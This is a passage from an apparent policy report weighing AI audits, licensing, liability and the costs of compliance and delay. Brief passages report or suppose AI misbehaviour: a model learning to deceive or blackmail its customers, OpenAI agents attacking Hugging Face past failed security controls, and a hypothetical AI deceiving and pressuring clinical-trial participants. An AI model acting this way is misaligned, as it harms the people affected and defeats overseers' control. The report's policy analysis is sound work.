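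This answers the objection for faults that cause harm slowly, because customers and courts have time to act on a report. It is much less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe within weeks of release, because somebody would need the power to act on the auditor's warning at once. The European Commission already has such a power over general-purpose models, so a legislature could combine private audits with emergency powers without licensing every release.

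The opposite complaint is that audits will become a box-ticking exercise that costs money without making anyone safer. The proposal treats this as a real risk, because companies tend to work on whatever is measured instead of the risk behind it, and official standards take years to update while AI changes within months. It would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose and change the tests, keep those tests secret from the company, and include open-ended attempts to break its safeguards. The auditor of auditors would look for sloppy work. Experience in financial auditing only partly supports this last remedy. The proposal itself reports that PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following procedures so mechanically that they risked missing serious problems.

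Requiring audits could make matters worse if it created more demand than competent auditors could meet, because firms would then have an incentive to churn out poor audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular public measurements of how many audits the field can carry out, and how well, to guide legislators before they require audits.

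## The case for lighter rules, and the questions on which the three views part

A third group would require neither government approval nor audits, or would keep both narrow. Some of its members want little regulation of any kind. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) favours light-touch rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and points out that Congress would have to override a presidential veto to pass anything heavier. Others take AI catastrophes seriously but think certifying models is a poor way to prevent them. People who make one of the arguments below often reject another, and several want some outside testing.

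### Harm depends on use

A phishing email can have the same text as an ordinary work email, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. Only the attachment does harm, and a language model that writes the message has no access to it, so the model can't distinguish a criminal from an office manager. The only way to guarantee that it never helps with phishing would be to have it refuse to write emails.

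The example comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The essay gives two similar examples. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about bioengineering, and a propagandist could have a model summarise real news accurately, then add the misleading context afterwards. Certifying a model as safe would therefore reveal little about the harm people could do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also want companies that host models to watch for misuse, because hundreds of queries from one account reveal more about a user's intentions than any single query.

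Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used this argument against an early version of the RAISE Act that still required audits. He thinks the real danger in chemical and biological weapons comes from access to the materials. Kristian Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, would focus on who can access the most sensitive capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks make on new customers. He also fears that giving oversight to a few licensed verifiers would slow the spread of defensive AI.

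Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents. They also want outsiders to lead the testing, because a developer may prefer not to find out that its model can automate a cyberattack. If it finds out and can't prevent this, it must either hold the model back or knowingly release a hacking tool.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan give a stronger reply in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and that its customers will usually be unable to detect this. A rule about how customers use the model makes little sense if the danger is that the model will blackmail them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging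 Face were doing internal research, so a rule against misuse by customers would not have covered them. But the security controls around those agents also failed, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that testing a model alone isn't enough.

Rules on use can also be heavier than rules on models. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected access to jobs, loans and many other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart criticises a similar Californian bill that would have treated a restaurant's scheduling program much like software that screens loan applicants. The state's water board warned that the bill could cover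 Excel workbooks.

### Compliance can crowd out safety

If a law rewards complete records, managers may move scarce safety specialists from finding faults to filling in forms. Rinehart thought the RAISE Act risked putting compliance ahead of safety in this way. He asked why a developer whose safeguards worked should have to keep test records for five years, and why a model that had passed an audit should still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness.

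Both requirements have a purpose, since investigators may need old records and an audit can become outdated. Rinehart gives no example of a developer that dropped safety work to meet a rule. He roughly estimated that complying with the act would take one full-time employee in the first year. That is a small diversion for a company that spends $100 million training a model, though it would matter more if the employee were one of the few people able to test for biological risks.

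The argument also assumes that developers would use the time for safety if the law left them alone. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and no outside standard prevented this.

Ball doubts that officials could write good safety standards, but he wants companies' claims checked. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in February 2026, describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model after SB 53 took effect. Within 24 hours, an activist group accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI's safety policy was ambiguous in places, and no trusted institution could settle the dispute, so people argued about it online. Ball wants private bodies to verify such claims, though he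 too worries about box-ticking.

Ball has interests on several sides of this question. He advises AVERI, the institute that promotes AI audits, and disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team.

### Rules can outlast the methods behind them

Ball's doubts about standards are partly about timing. He expects advanced AI to change both what safety standards can achieve and what they should require, and he thinks trying to write them now would probably make safety worse. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he mainly worries society will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic".

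The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations shows how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used it to decide which models to cover, and the three state laws now in force or about to take effect use the same figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves when it has more computing time to work on a question, so training no longer accounted for most of its ability. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Lawmakers would also have to decide what computing counts toward the total when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a failed training run from an earlier point.

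A law can avoid much of this problem by setting a goal and leaving the method to developers, as SB 53 largely does. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

Having no statute doesn't guarantee flexibility either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the June order barring only foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models led the company to cut off every customer. Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration didn't know what would get a model cleared. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes such improvisation to the absence of actual regulation. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), Londono instead wants clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies.

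### Liability and insurance

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites you, the neighbour has to pay, however strong the cage was. This is strict liability, which the law applies to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to such activities. He wants strict liability to be the main way of governing it.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. A government can tax carbon because each tonne does roughly the same damage, but it can't easily put a price on the risk of an AI release. Tracing a particular harm to a particular AI system afterwards is often easier. Weil argues that a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, including methods no regulator has thought of. Ordinary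 negligence law gives companies less reason to look for new methods, because it only requires them to take established precautions. A jury also knows how the system failed, which a regulator can't know before release.

The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its expected bill is only $100 million, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil accepts this criticism of existing law. He writes in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

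He would charge companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds the expected loss of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

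That award is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness, though he thinks courts or legislatures could change both rules. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and halving the estimate would halve the award. Weil replies that regulators have to make a similar estimate with less information.

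A bigger problem is that a court can award these damages only if a near miss happens. If a dangerous system had only a one in ten chance of producing a case like the clinical trial, a $2 billion award would add just $200 million to the company's expected costs. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk, and some companies couldn't pay that either. Weil concedes that liability works poorly when near misses are unlikely and, in an online discussion, that companies might prevent near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow these damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one.

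Weil would also make developers carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this insurance nor raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't deploy the model. Insurers would therefore help decide which models are deployed, and Weil admits the proposal is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. Insurers would need evidence to set a price, and the August opinion article in Fortune says they have no trusted, independent way to judge catastrophic risks. Requiring insurance could therefore create a need for the audits it was meant to replace. Insurers can run out of money too, so a policy with a limit far below $1 trillion would leave much of the original gap.

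Liability seems a good tool for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, but it is a weak substitute for checks before release where one failure could be catastrophic. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Gary Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Weil himself thinks direct regulation may be needed for openly released models and for security against foreign governments.

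### Rules for the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies instead of to particular models or uses. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. This threshold would spare startups, and officials can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Rules for companies would also cover dangers that don't come from a model's features, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable algorithm.

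One proposal is to supervise AI companies like banks. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. With this approach, AI regulators would not have to define a "new model". A developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and also whenever it made a decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

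A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot among so few companies, and the law already has ways to treat related firms as one. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They admit they don't have a very good answer to that, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

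Rules that regulate the company can still be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the duties would be, which could range from simple disclosure to independent audits to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. California's proposed AB 1, which also selects companies by their research spending, is much stricter than SB 53.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

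- How much does compliance cost relative to the engineering? If it takes a few employees at a company that spends billions, the case for lighter rules has to rest on something other than the bill.
- Do delay and fixed costs matter more than paperwork? Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of waiting is expensive. This counts mainly against approval, since an audit needn't hold up a release. Fixed costs count against both, because a small company has less revenue to spread them over.
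- Did certification make other industries safer? Aircraft and medicines might have improved anyway through better engineering, lawsuits and the investigation of failures.
- Do auditors report what they find when the company they examine pays them? Stout compares AI verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which had the same conflict of interest. If auditors stay quiet, the case for independent audits fails unless someone else chooses and pays them.
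- Can anyone test a general-purpose model meaningfully before release? Approval depends most on this, and audits less, because much of an audit concerns the company's practices. Liability depends on it least, since a court can wait to see what went wrong, but by then someone has been hurt.

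## What AI rules cost in staff, paperwork and fees

Published forecasts suggest that staff time, paperwork and outside fees would add at most a few percent to the cost of a frontier model. For a small AI system in a high-risk use, such as software that ranks job applicants, they could add 17 percent or more. A company that has to set up a quality management system for a single product could spend more on setting it up than on the product.

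The forecasts differ widely, mostly because their assumptions differ. An estimate of a rule's cost depends on how many AI systems the rule is assumed to cover and how much of the required work companies would do anyway (the business-as-usual baseline). If the cost is given as a percentage, it also depends on what spending it is compared with.

### Where the figure of 17 percent comes from

The best-known estimate comes from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the European Commission while the Commission was drafting the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) considered a typical custom AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five proposed requirements would create and estimated how long each would take using standard tables from the German government.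 The tasks came to about 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Security testing and other purchases added €5,500, and a fifth of a full-time employee's time added €12,800. The total was €29,277, or 17 percent of the development cost.

Almost two-thirds of the total cost would come from testing the system's accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and arranging for people to supervise it (€7,764). Documents and record-keeping would cost €4,390.

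The 17 percent figure applies to a company that does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues calculated that existing practice and growing experience would cut the average cost to €18,629, or 11 percent, by 2025. They ranked industries by how much data they use, assumed that the IT industry could avoid half the cost, and gave other industries a smaller saving that grew over time. Because they didn't measure what companies were already doing, the 11 percent is much less solid than the list of tasks behind the 17 percent.

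Some other assumptions make the cost look too low. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the pay of all in-house staff would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 percent of €170,000, although higher salaries would also make the system more expensive to develop. The study leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. It also compares what it calls an annual cost with a one-time development cost. If a company kept the extra staff for five years, it would spend about €80,000 on compliance, or 47 percent of the original development cost.

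A company that needs a notified body to examine its system would pay another €16,800 to €23,000, including the cost of preparing the file. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess their own systems and would avoid the notified body's fee.

Renda and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would count as high-risk. A 17 percent cost on a tenth of all AI spending equals 1.7 percent of total AI spending, or 1.1 percent after subtracting the baseline.

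### How the same study produced €31 billion

Later in 2021, Benjamin Mueller estimated a much higher cost in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

The €31 billion matches one row of figures in the CEPS-led study. That row shows what the EU would pay if the rules covered every AI system, no company already did any of the required work, and the AI market grew quickly. The annual cost rises from €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025 and totals €31.3 billion over the five years.

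CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that this "grossly exaggerates" the cost, because the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems and most companies already do some of the work. The table uses the study's yearly figures to show how much each objection matters. It gives the five-year cost to the EU under different assumptions, with the same fast-growing market throughout.

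| Share of AI spending covered | Companies do none of the work already | Companies do some of it already |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35 percent | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10 percent | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Coverage affects the cost much more than the baseline does. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary and that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. The Commission answered that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not timetabling software. Even if Mueller's 35 percent were right, the cost would be about a third of the announced total.

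Nobody knew the true share in 2021, and it has kept changing since. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that the draft Act defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a lot of ordinary software. The 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the old definition risked putting too many systems in the high-risk class.

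The two sides also argued about the baseline. The Commission said companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, that would undermine the need for the law. The Commission answered that people's safety and rights can't depend on companies' goodwill.

Mueller had a point, because a rule may be cheap only because it changes very little. But careless companies would pay more than the average, close to the full 17 percent, and would have the most safety work to add.

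### Which spending to compare the cost with

All these totals depend on an estimate of how much Europe spends on AI. Renda and colleagues used two market forecasts, which put EU investment in 2023 at €13 billion and €32 billion. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* later put 2023 investment at €257 billion.

The OECD counts much more, including public spending and, it appears, the pay of IT specialists and university teachers. Applying the 17 percent to its figure would give a cost of €44 billion for a single year. That result would be meaningless, because the percentage applies only to the kind of spending it was calculated from, and teachers' salaries don't require conformity assessments. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, avoid the problem by looking at individual organisations and leaving the wider economy for later.

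### The cost of a quality management system

The 17 percent figure excludes the largest expense in the study, the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimate that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get a single product through its conformity assessment. Maintaining the system would then cost €71,400 a year, mostly for one employee.

These figures come largely from one person, Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 respondents at a workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic. Designing the system is the biggest item, at €80,000 to €160,000. Another €62,550 pays for setting up and auditing an information security system, which, according to the study, was expected to become best practice under the Act.

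Mueller's release also warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS said the number was not in its study and guessed that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study does give a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. Mueller applied the upper end of that range to companies with up to 50 employees, for which the study gives €216,000 to €319,000.

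The Commission's reply was too optimistic. An official told Tech Monitor that most of these companies would have no additional costs because they already have a quality management system. But according to the study the Commission had paid for, even upgrading an existing system and certifying one product would cost a 100-person company €117,750 to €174,800.

Even a company with 50 employees would pay at least €216,000 in the first year for a new system and one product, more than the €170,000 it costs to develop the study's typical AI product. But a company can spread most of this expense across its products. If a company with 100 employees had ten such products and the shared costs didn't grow, those costs would equal 15 to 21 percent of total development costs in the first year and much less afterwards.

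### General-purpose models

Compliance takes a smaller share of spending on a large general-purpose model, because development costs so much more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts it at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. The Future Society is a nonprofit that favours stricter rules than those then under negotiation, so a low figure helped its case. But it based its estimate on the most demanding draft available, a European Parliament text that called for independent experts to help evaluate models. The final Act lets providers run the evaluations themselves.

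The group published its assumptions, so anyone can rebuild the estimate. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, it has three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, €644,000.** Five extra employees work for a little over five months on San Francisco salaries.
- **External evaluation, €410,000.** Outside experts spend 30 days on the model at $3,000 a day, and their organisation charges another €30,000. The developer's own staff help them. The group also assumes a 90 percent chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation.
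- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** Most of this is the €330,000 from the CEPS-led study, so it too goes back to Cobbaert's medical device company.

The total cost is €1.41 million, against an investment of €1.99 billion. If the group underestimated the cost by a factor of 100, it would be €141 million, or about 7% of the investment.

| Training operations | Investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment | Share if compliance cost 100 times as much |
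|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34 percent | More than 130 percent |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42 percent | 42 percent |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07 percent | 7 percent |

For the largest models, the conclusion holds even with an error this large. It is less certain for smaller models, because compliance costs fall much more slowly than investment as models get smaller.

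The €1.99 billion investment figure is high because about 97 percent of it is the full purchase price of chips and other hardware, which the developer can use again. The group justifies counting the full price by saying that a developer has to raise the money for the whole cluster before it can train anything. But if one model used up only a tenth of the hardware's value, the investment would fall to about €244 million and the share would rise to 0.6 percent.

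The group's list of costs also has no separate item for the computing time used in tests or for fixing dangerous faults. The group assumes that the second evaluation always succeeds, so its estimate describes a model with no serious problem, the case where a safety rule is least needed.

Outside evaluators may also charge more than the group expected. The group calculated that one thorough evaluation costs about €113,000, excluding the developer's own staff. Brundage and colleagues expect even the simplest of their four levels of audit to cost at least $300,000, though this is also an estimate, and the audit covers a company's practices as well as its models.

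Compliance costs are a larger share of training costs when audits are more thorough and models are cheaper to train. An early text of New York's RAISE Act applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. The Future Society's figures for internal evaluation and documentation come to about $1.1 million. Adding a $1 million audit brings the total to $2.1 million, or about 2 percent of the training cost for a model at that threshold. With a continuous audit at $5 million a year instead, the share would be about 6 percent. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the shares would be 0.2 and 0.6 percent, and a developer that released several models a year could spread the audit fee among them.

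The direct cost of documentation, testing and audits is a weak argument against requiring them of frontier developers. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change that conclusion. Developers may have more trouble finding qualified auditors than paying them.

### Asking language models for an estimate

Rinehart, the American Enterprise Institute analyst who criticised the RAISE Act, used leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with an early text of the act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that.

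Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is small next to the cost of a frontier model. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, that time would cost about $416,000, or 0.4 percent of the $100 million training cost at which the bill began to apply. Fees for the outside audits in the bill's early text would be extra.

It is hard to know how reliable these answers are, because the act was not yet law and the language models had no record of anyone complying with it. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had already tried the method on other rules, telling ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. One of these, a proposed federal rule, would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours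 for each of 15 companies. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, although he calls all the estimates "heroic". His results support this conclusion better for later years than for the first. For California's rules on automated decisions, all three language models he used predicted higher ongoing costs than the state did, but ChatGPT's first-year range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official range of 240 to 360. The three models were also trained on much the same text, so they could all make the same mistake.

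Rinehart has better evidence that official estimates are unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

### California's privacy rules

The same article gives totals for California that are much larger than the yearly costs it quotes would produce. California was writing rules that would require many businesses to assess privacy risks and give people some control over automated decisions about them. The state's economists expected the risk assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Over ten years, those costs add up to between $486 million and $765 million, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion.

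The total for automated decisions has the same problem. A first-year cost of $835 million followed by $125 million to $250 million a year adds up to $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion, but Rinehart gives $18 billion to $28 billion. Both totals are about nine times too high, even though he says he discounted future costs, which should have made the totals lower than a simple sum. His preferred totals, which assume that all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, are also far higher than his inputs would produce.

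The state's final estimate, since published in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, puts the ten-year cost at $621 million for risk assessments and $448 million for automated decisions. The whole package costs $4.8 billion, but 71 percent of that is for cybersecurity audits, which are not specific to AI.

The agency had earlier estimated that the package would cost $9.7 billion. Its estimate fell partly because it weakened the rules. It limited the automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, so it now expects them to cover only 5,233 businesses. Their estimated cost of $448 million is about $86,000 per business over ten years. The agency also removed some of the required paperwork and reduced its estimate of the hours needed.

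The estimate also fell partly because the agency changed its baseline. Existing law requires businesses to take reasonable security measures, so the agency decided that all of them should already be using a recognised cybersecurity framework. It therefore applied a 30 percent reduction in audit hours to every business instead of only some, which lowered the estimate without saving any business money.

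The agency's forecast of benefits is harder to believe. It raised its ten-year estimate from $186 billion to $282 billion after weakening the rules and phasing in the audits more slowly. All of the $282 billion comes from an expected drop in cybercrime losses, which the agency credits to the audits and risk assessments. It puts no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules, so they can't be compared with the rules' $448 million cost.

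### Forecasts and actual spending

All the AI estimates above are forecasts, and several concern rules that have yet to take effect, so nobody can have measured the full cost of those rules. Between 2021 and 2025, CEPS and Mueller argued about costs, but the EU's high-risk duties won't begin until December 2027. California's automated-decision rules apply to businesses from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

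The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, said in a 2026 text that delays to technical standards and national arrangements had made preparing for the EU rules more burdensome than expected. A company that doesn't know which tests will satisfy the law may do too many, or do the wrong ones and have to start again. Renda and colleagues warned that costs would be high at first, but their calculation assumes that the company knows what it has to do.

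Frontier developers are better placed to say what compliance costs, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 already apply to them. They should have records of the staff and fees, but they would still have to separate the extra work from the testing and reporting they did before the rules applied.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shows how difficult it can be to estimate compliance costs. A 2013 forecast put the average cost for a small or medium-sized company at €3,000 to €7,200 a year. Renda and colleagues collected several surveys of what companies spent. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51 percent had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18 percent had spent more. A 2020 report by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, found that 74 percent of small and medium-sized companies had spent more than $100,000. Depending on the survey, the forecast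 was either roughly right or far too low.

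## What delay costs, and which companies bear it

Delaying the release of a finished model could cost the largest AI developers hundreds of times as much as the paperwork. Fixed costs are a greater burden for small companies, because an audit or a set of written procedures costs them nearly as much as it costs a large rival.

### Four weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week, so a $1 million audit would cost about eight minutes of revenue. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent from the day it went on sale, a review that delayed it by four weeks would cost the company about $130 million a week in lost revenue, or a little over $0.5 billion in all.

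The 10 percent is only an assumption. The same delay would cost about $105 million if the model added 2 percent, and about $1.6 billion if it added 30 percent. New models can also come with lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Lost profit is also smaller than lost revenue, because the computing needed to serve customers is expensive. If the lost sales earned only Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, the company would lose about $78 million in profit. The actual loss would probably be higher, since Anthropic would already have paid to train the model.

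Some of the revenue might be delayed rather than lost. Suppose the model would sell for 26 weeks before a successor replaced it, and would bring in an extra $3.4 billion. If a review delays the model by four weeks and the successor comes out on schedule, the company loses four weeks of those sales. If the successor is also delayed by four weeks, the model still sells for 26 weeks, and the company receives the same money four weeks late. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, that costs about $26 million. The actual cost depends largely on how many customers switch to a rival in the meantime. A review that finishes while the developer is still running its own tests adds no delay cost.

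Anthropic has had one forced delay, when the government's June order froze its most powerful models. Its revenue still grew 47 percent in the following quarter, down from 144 percent in the quarter before. Too much else changed over those months to tell from these figures what the freeze cost.

### A three-month review

Delay costs a company more when its rivals are improving quickly. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

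At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, in three months. A model might enter a three-month review with a horizon of 27 hours, equal to that of its best rivals. If the rivals did not have to wait, their horizon would reach about 48 hours by the end of the review, and the reviewed model's would be 56 percent of that. After a 30-day review, the longest that Hassabis proposes, it would be about 83 percent of its rivals' horizon.

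The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would mean that horizons grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in three months. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

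A model that can work alone for longer doesn't bring in proportionally more revenue, because many customers have no use for two days of unsupervised work. If every developer waits the same three months, their order doesn't change and the public gets each model later. A review sets a developer back against its competitors only to the extent that they escape it, perhaps because they are abroad or below the law's threshold.

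### Users, rivals and harms avoided

A developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what society loses from a delay. It overstates the loss when customers buy from a rival instead, because the rival gains much of what the developer loses. But it leaves out whatever the new model would have been worth to users beyond its price. For example, a software company may have to wait four weeks for a better tool for finding security flaws, though the delay also keeps the tool from criminals.

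The sum also leaves out any harm the review prevents. If the full cost is $0.5 billion, a four-week review would pay for itself by cutting the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. For a $1 billion incident, roughly the minimum property damage that the American state laws count as catastrophic, it would have to cut the chance by about 50 percentage points. Delaying every major release is therefore much easier to justify as protection against enormous disasters than against moderate ones, and in both cases the review has to be able to find the danger.

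### Fixed costs and the size of the company

A $1 million audit is a small expense for a frontier developer, but it would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $5 million a year. This is the main reason laws on frontier models exempt developers below certain levels of revenue or computing power.

Fixed costs can also determine which companies stay in a market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that companies are more willing to pay the fixed costs of EU rules if they earn more in the EU. A small foreign firm with few European customers may find it cheaper to stop serving them than to comply.

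The best evidence on this comes from the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of every size. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent.

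The apps that left had few users, so their disappearance did little harm. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the value users get from apps, beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. That figure excludes any benefit from better privacy.

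The law covered apps worldwide if they handled Europeans' data, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps and relies mostly on timing. New apps also became rarer on Apple's store, which makes a change in Google's own policies an unlikely cause, but a general slowdown in the app business could have produced much the same pattern. A survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence: one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching an app they had already developed.

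Two studies of websites found that the market for web technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, became more concentrated. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 leading sites. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of outside suppliers fell by 15 percent for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration rose by 17 percent. *European privacy law and global markets for data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and also found rising concentration. Janßen and colleagues note that both studies found the drop in the use of suppliers to be temporary.

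The average cost to business seems to have been modest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites one study that found a 2.1 percent fall in technology companies' profits, and another in which firms stored 26 percent less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It describes the heavier burden on small firms as the more robust finding. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) finds that small websites were vulnerable to losing visits, but that the effect did not shrink steadily as sites got larger.

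The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI rules because it also restricts how companies make money. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. Requiring companies to test and document a model adds costs without taking away a source of income, so it would probably drive out fewer products than the GDPR did. Requiring them to wait for approval might drive out more, since a startup with one product has nothing else to sell while it waits.

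### Too few assessors and missing standards

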